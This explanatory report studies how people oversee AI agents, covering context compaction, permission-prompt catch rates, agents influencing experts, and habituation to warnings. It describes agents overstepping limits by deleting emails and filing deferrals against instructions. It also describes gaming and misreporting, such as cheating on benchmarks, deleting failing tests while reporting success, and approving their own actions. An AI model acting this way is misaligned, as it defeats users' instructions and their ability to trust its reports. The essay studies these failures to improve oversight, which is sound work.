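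Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 messages. Whenever the agent stopped, a script sent a message such as "Continue." or "Keep going." but never authorised a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

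Estimates of how often summaries drop rules vary widely. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted rules into long records, the summaries kept 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. The results may differ partly because the first study relied mainly on smaller open models and inserted many rules that had little to do with the surrounding work.

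The 81% is less reassuring because summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with only 6.2% of requirements about what to build. An instruction like "don't touch the login code" is one of the kinds that summaries lose most often. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The model can also recover much of what it is building from the files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

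The losses add up because each new summary draws on the last one. On a benchmark task with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.51 of the three rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker could steer a summary into leaving out a legitimate rule.

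An agent cannot report breaking a rule that is no longer in its record. If the lost rule was not to edit the login code, the agent's summary at the end of the turn would list its login edits without comment, and only a user who remembered the rule would notice the violation.

### Questions the agent answers for itself

Users rarely specify everything, so an agent often has to choose between asking and guessing. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often guess. They propose complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on those answers after the user has supplied the missing facts.

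Some apparent drift comes from a guess about unclear instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, GPT-5 mini returned fully to its goal when the instructions made clear that its budget included the stocks it already held, but struggled to when they left this unclear.

A developer writing for O'Reilly describes a more striking case, in which an agent asked a question and then recorded its own answer. The developer was using Claude Cowork to plan releases of an open-source tool, send instructions to a second agent and review the results. There was no deadline, and the developer had told the agent to put every outstanding fix into the current release, but it kept proposing to postpone some of them to a later version that nobody had planned. In one message, it quoted the developer's instruction accurately and still listed some fixes as acceptable to postpone.

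Later, while sorting two concerns from a code review, the agent wrote that it would defer both unless the developer wanted them fixed now. In the same response, before the developer could reply, it filed a work item that marked both as "deferred to v1.5.8".

A search through about six weeks of chats found more than a dozen attempts to defer work, five of which directly contradicted the rule while the rule was still in the conversation. The second agent, which had a separate record, did the same. Compaction can't explain the cases in which the agent quoted the rule while breaking it, and asking that agent to restate its limits would not have exposed the problem.

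The developer blames "continuation pressure", a tendency to end every reply with another action queued, so the user has to refuse in order to stop. This is a guess from one person's chats, based partly on asking the model about its own behaviour, and the developer warns that such explanations are unreliable. The remedy was a written rule that the agent end its replies at "done" with nothing queued. The old pattern had not returned after hundreds of turns.

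The agent's question was visible at the end of the turn, but it looked open. A user who typed "continue" would have accepted the deferral, perhaps without meaning to, and a loop that sends the next prompt automatically would have accepted it every time. Other assumptions never reach the user even as a question, because an agent that doesn't notice an ambiguity has nothing to ask or report.

### Work that passes its tests

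An agent may also pursue something measurable instead of what the user wanted. In the benchmark with the three anti-cheating rules, an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch, and its score is the share of tests that the new version passes. A copy of the original, or new code wrapped around it, could also pass the tests, so the instructions forbid both.

Salle and colleagues found that some agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing rules in a summary could not have started it. The researchers suggest that cheating may even cause the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on this benchmark involved cheating.

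A user who looks at the test results at the end of such a run sees a success. The agent's summary is especially likely to mislead here because it reports the measure the agent has been pursuing. The bug-fixing agent described earlier, for example, deleted two failing tests and then reported that all tests passed. To find the problem, a user would have to look at how the agent got its result, for instance whether it changed the tests or downloaded anything. A permission prompt for either action would show the user that evidence before the agent acted, though it would look like another routine request.

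### What a re-prompt adds

A re-prompt gives the user a reason to look at the work and a chance to add new information. The user can restate a limit that a summary left out, correct an early assumption or answer an open question.

In the inbox experiment, bare messages such as "continue" left the agent with only what the compaction summary had kept. When the researchers restated the original limit in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

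Repeating a rule helps, but the agent can still break it, and thirteen is still a lot for an instruction it had just received. In one case, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, much as the agent in the O'Reilly account had answered its own question.

Software can do some of this restating. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model collect standing rules from the user's messages and attach the list to each summary. The list captured more than 90% of the rules, and a model followed the rule on at least 93% of test questions, up from about 54%.

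Re-prompting can itself make models perform worse when it adds requirements a little at a time. Laban and colleagues took 600 tasks, split each instruction into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One maths problem began "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages gave the number of snowballs he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the original instruction at once. It was only about 5% lower when all the pieces were listed in a single message, so the rewording explained little of the drop. The models' best results fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction across just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

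The researchers then tested whether repetition would help, using two models and four kinds of task. The scores are out of 100.

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piece by piece, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Piece by piece, then everything again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

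Restating everything at the end recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost. The model's earlier attempts were still in the record, and Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on such attempts.

Newer models have the same problem. Li and colleagues repeated the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the drop depended on the task and the model. A model's score on complete instructions did not predict how well it did when the instructions came in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model could retrieve documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, although follow-up questions may be harder.

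Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that models are capable enough but misread what the user means. If so, better clarification could help even with the same model.

A pause may do no harm when someone has described the task fully and only types "continue", since the simulated users were supplying missing requirements. The results matter more for people who use pauses to work out what they want, or who discover at a pause that the agent has misunderstood them. They would probably do better to start a new conversation with the whole corrected request. In the migration, a developer who noticed the login edits at the 25-step limit could type "continue, but leave the login code alone", but those edits would still be in the agent's record. Undoing them and starting again, with a request that names the billing folder and the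 shared helper as the only places to change, would remove the precedent and restate the limit.

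## How often do people catch a problem at a pause?

The figures that products collect from ordinary use are a poor guide to how often a developer would spot something like the login edits.

### Approval rates and catch rates

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it. If 3% of requests are bad, a reviewer who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes also approves 97%.

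How often people refuse depends on how common bad requests are, how many of those people catch, and how often they refuse good requests:

refusal rate = (share of bad requests × catch rate) + (share of good requests × false refusal rate)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 30, while someone who refuses 30 requests at random will catch about one of the bad ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but their catch rates are 100% and about 3%.

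Dangerous requests are probably much rarer than refusals. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the 30 refusals per 1,000 requests have some other cause, such as a wrong file or a change of mind. A user who stopped catching dangerous requests would go from refusing 3.0% of requests to 2.9%, and nobody watching the approval rate would notice.

Ordinary usage records don't show which requests are bad, so researchers can't measure a catch rate from them alone. They can instead plant a problem and count how many people stop it.

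### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

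Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. With this many testers, chance would rarely move the overall rate by more than about two percentage points.

The decline is steep, but even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command. Most of the failure was therefore present before repeated prompts had much time to wear people down. On these figures, users would still approve most dangerous commands from an agent that asked only a few times per session.

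The 5% may overstate how often testers noticed the danger. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts, but ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all requests. If the testers were similar, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than any other. Some of the decline could also be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later results. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command.

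The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. A tester who approved the deletion of a database lost nothing, and might have read the prompt more carefully if their own work had been at risk. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% is an average across people. It could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that all of them read only some prompts. In the first case, an organisation could give the approvals to the people who are reliably careful, but in the second, choosing different approvers wouldn't help. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would distinguish the two cases.

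It's also unclear how well the testers could judge what they saw. The announcement calls them professional testers, but Willison, commenting on it, describes a chart that calls them developers. Some professional testers may not know what a given shell command does. Anthropic doesn't list the commands, but its automated reviewer blocked 89% of them, so most were at least recognisable as dangerous.

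Anthropic, which commissioned the comparison, also had an interest in a low figure for human reviewers, because it was replacing them with a model by default and sells longer agent runs. Nothing suggests that the count is wrong. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about blocking malicious instructions, but readily accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. An outside group could still easily get a different percentage with other commands.

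The study's biggest limitation here is that it tested a dangerous command, and most drift doesn't look like that. A command that wipes a database is alarming by itself, but a person would notice a problem with an edit to a shared helper only if they remembered that the job was supposed to stay in the billing folder. People probably catch drift at a permission prompt less often than they caught these commands.

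Some evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. This doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the similar actions that users refused, and some of the harmful ones may have run under an allow-rule without prompting the user.

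### A simulated day with an assistant

In Yan's study of permission policies, also from August 2026, people caught far more. Her 113 participants were adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. None of the actions affected a real account. The session took about 11 minutes.

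The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- 44 people had a model decide first. It let eight actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the person.
- 35 people began by writing a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. A rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

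The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when a prompt appeared. The last column covers only people whose own rule was "ask".

| Action nobody had asked for | Person decides every action | Model decides first | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
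| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided whether to allow each action refused 142 of 238 overreaching requests, or 59.7%. They allowed 94.1% of the required actions, so they were telling the two apart rather than just refusing a lot.

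Participants approved about 73% of requests across all 18 actions. If only 3% of the requests had overreached, and participants had judged each kind just as well as before, they would have approved more than 92%. They would have looked much more careless just because problems were rarer.

Allowing an action that nobody requested isn't always a mistake. A phone call to confirm a flight does little harm, and many participants may have welcomed it. Excluding that call, the group that decided every action refused 68% of the overreaching actions. Yan scores each action against the assigned task, but a user supervising their own assistant can extend the task on the spot.

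One comparison uses the participants' own standards instead. Before the simulated day, everyone said what an assistant should do automatically, ask about, or never do. In the group with rules, people who had answered "never" to the matching question received 56 prompts for overreaching actions and approved 24. Yan notes that they may have reconsidered for good reasons once they saw the particular case, and the study can't distinguish that from a lapse.

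The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Their approval rate isn't directly comparable with the other groups' rates, because someone determined to refuse could have written "never" and would then have seen no prompt. But that can't account for the whole difference. For spending money, 31 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 bought the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused it, 54% of the group would have bought it, compared with 32% of the people who decided every action.

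Yan can't say why. People who have just written rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk, but that is a guess. She also assigned later recruits only to this group to even out the numbers, though the pattern was similar among the participants first assigned at random. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

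### From 14% to 60%

People refused an unwanted lounge pass four times as often in one experiment as they refused a destructive command in the other. That probably doesn't mean people are four times better at refusing lounge passes. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap, but the details make some explanations more likely than others.

The number of prompts can explain only a little of the difference. Yan's participants saw 18 at most, while some of Anthropic's testers had seen more than 50 when the dangerous command arrived. But even early in a session, testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, far below 60%.

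Problems were also much more common in the simulated day, where seven of the 18 actions overreached. Someone who had just refused to let the assistant read their bank records had a reason to read the next request, while a tester in Anthropic's study might approve dozens of ordinary commands and meet one bad one. This difference probably affected how often people caught problems. Within Yan's study, though, people did no better when problems were more common. When the model decided first, seven of every ten prompts concerned overreach, and people approved slightly more of it.

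Plain wording probably helped a great deal. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, such as "Read your private messages", and included the amount, recipient or data involved. Participants saw the technical name only if they opened an information box. With a shell command, the user has to work out the consequence, and a destructive command may differ from a harmless one by a few characters. Yan's participants responded to the descriptions. When they decided every action, 88% allowed the phone call but only 21% allowed the public post.

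The mismatch with the task was also easier to see, because confirming a trip doesn't require reading private messages. In software work, deleting files and installing packages are often part of the job, and the user has to know the project to tell when they aren't.

Yan's participants had also been warned, in effect, by the questions they answered beforehand, which described much of the overreach they were about to see, including an assistant that reads private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". The instructions then told them that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if they were supervising a new assistant. Because supervising was their only job, they had less reason to hurry than Anthropic's testers, who had come for a coding study in which permission prompts interrupted the work.

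People using a coding agent are usually in a position like that of Anthropic's testers. They want the code, the requests are technical, and bad requests are rare. Expecting a catch rate near 60% at the step-12 prompt in the library migration would be optimistic. Rewriting the prompt as "This edit changes code used by login and reporting, outside the billing folder" would bring it closer to Yan's conditions, at least in wording.

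### A rejected plan is not always a caught error

Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more, which is probably right. Users can compare a written plan with what they wanted, whereas a permission request often arrives while they are thinking about something else. Users who switch on plan mode have also asked to see a plan, so they are already inclined to read it.

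But refusing a command usually means "don't do that", while rejecting a plan may mean "use the other library", "do the tests first" or "this is fine, but make it smaller". A person who reads every plan and likes most of them could still reject a third of them.

Developers can often disagree, for good reasons, about whether a plan is "bad" in the sense of the formula above, but they would rarely disagree about a command that wipes a live database. The 39% therefore includes changes of preference and requirements that the user thought of only while reading, as well as caught errors. A study could begin to separate these by planting a definite flaw in some plans, such as a step that would delete customer records, and counting how many people object to that step.

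Learning what a user prefers is still valuable, so plan approval may well be more useful than its catch rate alone suggests. The 61% of plans that users accept are harder to interpret, because some users will have weighed the alternatives and others will have found nothing obviously wrong with the plan they saw.

### Whose decision is it?

An experiment from October 2026 bears on those accepted proposals. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate a farming programme with the help of Claude Code. All 50 specialised in causal inference, which means estimating what caused an outcome, and the data they used here did not come from an experiment. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to check the common assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions.

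The programme offered subsidised advice to the members of a fictional cooperative. Each participant played the lead analyst, who had to estimate the programme's effect on productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

Four analytical decisions came before the recommendation, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

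- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs;
- compare the farms' levels of productivity after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much the two groups of farms changed over time;
- assess the programme for the full membership, or only for the farms that enrolled;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

A coin flip, which the participants didn't know about, determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the recommendation itself. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option.

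On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. This somewhat overstates the agent's influence, because a coin decided which option it favoured and participants would have matched it half the time even if they had ignored it. A better measure is that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

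The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its leaning moved that choice by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This is plausible because how an analyst measures productivity and weights the farms can decide whether the programme reaches the board's threshold. If a person pauses only to approve the conclusion, earlier choices may have already settled it.

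Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant took one. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even among participants who had taken a position, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

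Participants who went along with the agent were not necessarily careless. Both options were defensible, the participants were new to farming data, and people with no strong view often accept a colleague's suggestion. The 86% bears on whether a pause produces a human judgment somewhat independent of the agent's, which people also expect from it. Because both options were defensible, the figure is not a rate of missed errors and can't be compared with the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command.

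Participants often didn't acknowledge the agent's influence when they explained their decisions. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest, according to KIberblick.

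Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. The second is the harder test, because a participant in the trial could have explained a choice by repeating the agent's argument, but the agent rarely gave reasons for choosing the other option.

The agent also improved the work in ways that are easier to check. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The drop in flaws was not among the four effects the researchers had registered in advance, so it deserves a little more caution than the main result. If it holds, the agent settled most of the questions meant for the analysts' own judgment while also removing most of the serious mistakes,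 so a reviewer checking the finished analysis for errors would have little to find.

The trial's findings are limited in how widely they apply because it used only one task and synthetic data, and the agent had instructions to promote one side. Nearly a third of the participants had two years or less of experience in analysis, although IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the effect. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

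An agent with no assigned side isn't neutral either. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran one without the hidden instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, a coin flip sent different analysts in different directions, but in ordinary use, many teams using the same model could lean the same way and mistake the result for independent agreement.

People can also follow advice towards a plainly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues with 233 participants and three AI advisers, two of which secretly aimed to promote an inferior option. Each case had four options, one of which was best by design, and an inferior one might be a product that didn't exist. The misleading advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up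 to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still called them helpful. The conversations were about shopping and personal problems, and no agent was carrying out work.

Expertise may help more when there is something definite to check. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals as they talked through a data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. With only 20 people, the evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the judgment-calls trial, where experience helped little on questions with no single right answer.

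Someone reading a plan is in much the same position as the analysts, because the agent proposes first and usually argues for one approach. Suppose the migration plan had proposed editing the shared helper directly, when the agent could also have made a separate copy for billing. Either could be reasonable. A developer who authorised the edit by accepting the plan might have authorised the copy just as readily if the agent had proposed that. KIberblick suggests writing down a preference before prompting the agent. This takes a minute and gives the developer something of their own to compare the plan with.

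## Why do people stop reading a prompt they see every day?

Anthropic's catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% within a single session. Two possible explanations are that people stop noticing what the prompts contain, or that they decide reading them isn't worth the time. Most of the evidence comes from research on computer security warnings, which, like permission prompts, interrupt someone to report a possible problem and ask whether to go ahead anyway.

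### Not noticing and not bothering

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Someone who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing the trains. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain it as a comparison the brain makes automatically. The first time people see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When something similar appears later, they rely on the model and look less closely at what is in front of them.

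Habituation happens without any decision and usually without awareness. Vance and colleagues also distinguish it from habit, which is a learned action such as pressing Enter whenever a certain box appears. A user can have both problems at once, pressing Enter without noticing what the box contains.

Someone who has decided not to read prompts knows it and can give a reason, such as never having seen one that mattered. They might change their mind after hearing that a colleague's database was deleted. A habituated person may sincerely intend to read every prompt and still miss what it contains, so a reminder to be careful will probably help them less. Surveys also measure habituation poorly, because people can't report a change they haven't noticed.

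### Warnings in a brain scanner

Anderson, Vance and colleagues looked for habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes their summary, which reports a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing areas after only the second exposure to a warning. Activity fell further with each repetition. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) adds that the drop was larger for security warnings than for images of ordinary software.

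That experiment covered one session, so it couldn't show whether attention recovers overnight. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days while tracking their eye movements. Participants saw 260 images a day for three seconds each and rated how serious each one was. Twenty warnings always looked the same and appeared four times a day. Another 20 appeared just as often but changed each time, for example by gaining a symbol, turning red in the background or jiggling as they appeared. The researchers also showed new images of ordinary software each day to help separate habituation from general tiredness.

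Attention fell within each day and over the week. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

Few people see 160 warnings in half an hour, and a sample of 15 is small. Lower brain activity also doesn't prove that someone would make a worse decision, since a familiar image may take less effort to recognise. To test whether habituation affects behaviour, the researchers needed a setting where people could accept or refuse something.

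### Three weeks in an app store

Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and asked students to use it every weekday for three weeks, installing and ranking three apps each day. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these rules and were warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. They believed that the store had no connection to the researchers, who in fact controlled it and had checked that the apps were safe.

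The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission.

For 55 of the students, the warning always had the same design, although the permissions it listed varied. They refused 87% of the risky apps at the start but 55% after three weeks. The other 47 saw a warning whose appearance kept changing, and their refusal rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

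This comparison is the best evidence here that habituation affects decisions. A new background colour has nothing to do with whether an app is dangerous, so someone who had deliberately decided that the warnings didn't matter should have ignored them in any colour. Yet the changing design prevented about two thirds of the fall. In a final survey, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, so they still cared about the risks in principle.

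Some of the remaining decline may have been deliberate. Students who accepted a risky app suffered no obvious harm, and those who refused one had to find another to review. The study's design doesn't separate deliberate choices from habituation to the warning's general form.

Permission prompts from a coding agent also keep the same layout while their contents change. The students' performance got worse with about five prompts a day, and an agent can show that many in a few minutes.

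### What 25 million browser warnings showed

People paid more attention to warnings in real browsers than laboratory studies had suggested. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed about 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed in spring and early summer 2013 to users who had agreed to share their data. The table gives the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

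| What the warning was about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| A site that may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| A site that imitates another to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A connection that may not be private (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost always correct, and most people heeded them. SSL warnings were often false alarms because a badly configured website can trigger the same message as an attack. People may have learned which warnings to trust, but this can't explain why Chrome users dismissed SSL warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users.

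Akhawe and Felt suggest several reasons for this gap. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and called the connection "untrusted". Firefox also remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one suspicious site but visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, so its remaining warnings may have been for sites where users felt they had less to lose.

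In a later experiment, the warning's design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They used simpler language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". After release, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. But users still understood the warnings poorly, so the new design had led many people to the safe choice without helping them judge the risk.

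That works for a browser because turning back is nearly always safe. But a permission prompt that steers an agent's user towards "deny" would stop a lot of good work, so the user has to understand the request.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings for the most common SSL error, which made up 56% of the browser's SSL warnings, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which made up 17.6% of SSL warnings, users clicked through 57.4% of the time, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. We would expect this pattern if people pay less attention to the warnings they see most often, though the errors also differ in other ways.

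### What brought attention back

Changing a warning's appearance helped throughout the three-week app-store study, the longest of these experiments. But the researchers had to keep supplying new designs, and adherence still fell by 11 percentage points. We don't know whether the advantage would last for months.

Another approach is to make people deal with the important part of a message before they can continue. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested security dialogs that highlighted the key information or temporarily blocked the risky option. Felt and colleagues report that small hurdles like these improved people's decisions about installing software. In browsers, hurdles raised the share of warnings that people heeded by 2% to 15%, depending on how complex the hurdles were.

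An extra click may do little by itself. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, but Chrome's had the higher click-through rate. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. An extra step is more likely to help if it involves the content, for instance by asking the user to select the file that a command will delete. But people could get used to that too if they had to do it fifty times a day.

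Showing fewer prompts also helps. In 2013 experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, only 14% of participants who had seen a dialog many times in quick succession immediately noticed that its text had changed. In a 2014 follow-up, the share who immediately noticed the change fell to about a third as the researchers showed the dialog more often, according to a summary by Vance and colleagues.

Participants in many warning experiments had little to lose by clicking through, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated an earlier habituation study with a monetary incentive. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) classes the incentive as a change of method, so the study wasn't an exact repeat. The longer studies that support the original brain-imaging result share some of its researchers,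 so independent replication would strengthen the case.

A break from warnings also restores some attention. In the app-store study, students were more likely to refuse a risky app after at least a day without seeing a warning. Someone who uses a coding agent every working day gets few such breaks.

Habituation to one kind of message can also spread to others that look similar. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* describes people carrying their disregard for warnings from one setting to another. This could help explain why Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands even early in a session, since they had presumably dismissed thousands of dialog boxes before the study. This spread is also a reason to make a request to delete a database look different from a request to run the tests. Felt and colleagues similarly reserved a red background for the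 browser warnings they considered most serious.

### When the agent's user stops reviewing

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve without reading after many similar requests. Habituation can cause it, but so can boredom, deadlines or a deliberate choice to save time. Evidence from agent users suggests that all of these contribute.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, somebody had suffered confirmed harm. The rest described working attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set and then reviewed its work.

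User review was counted as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned on a mode that skips all prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups.

These are different failures, and habituation doesn't directly explain either of them. A user who has switched off prompts has nothing to read. Zhong and colleagues say that people accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. That sounds more like a decision than a lapse of attention. Habituation may contribute, since it is easy to give up prompts you no longer take in.

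Even careful reading may not help if the prompt is uninformative. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt displayed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for both words. The prompt also included an option to stop being asked about the editing command. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code is in the file, which the prompt doesn't show.

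The 105 reports don't show how often user review fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked and nobody knows how many approvals these reports came from. Failed user review was also a less common factor than mistakes by the model (168 reports) or failures in the agent's software (218). The researchers conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything. That is plausible, but incident reports can't establish it.

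For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." The true share may be higher, because people like to seem careful and find it hard to notice their own habituation. The sample came from professional contacts and online communities, so it may not represent developers in general.

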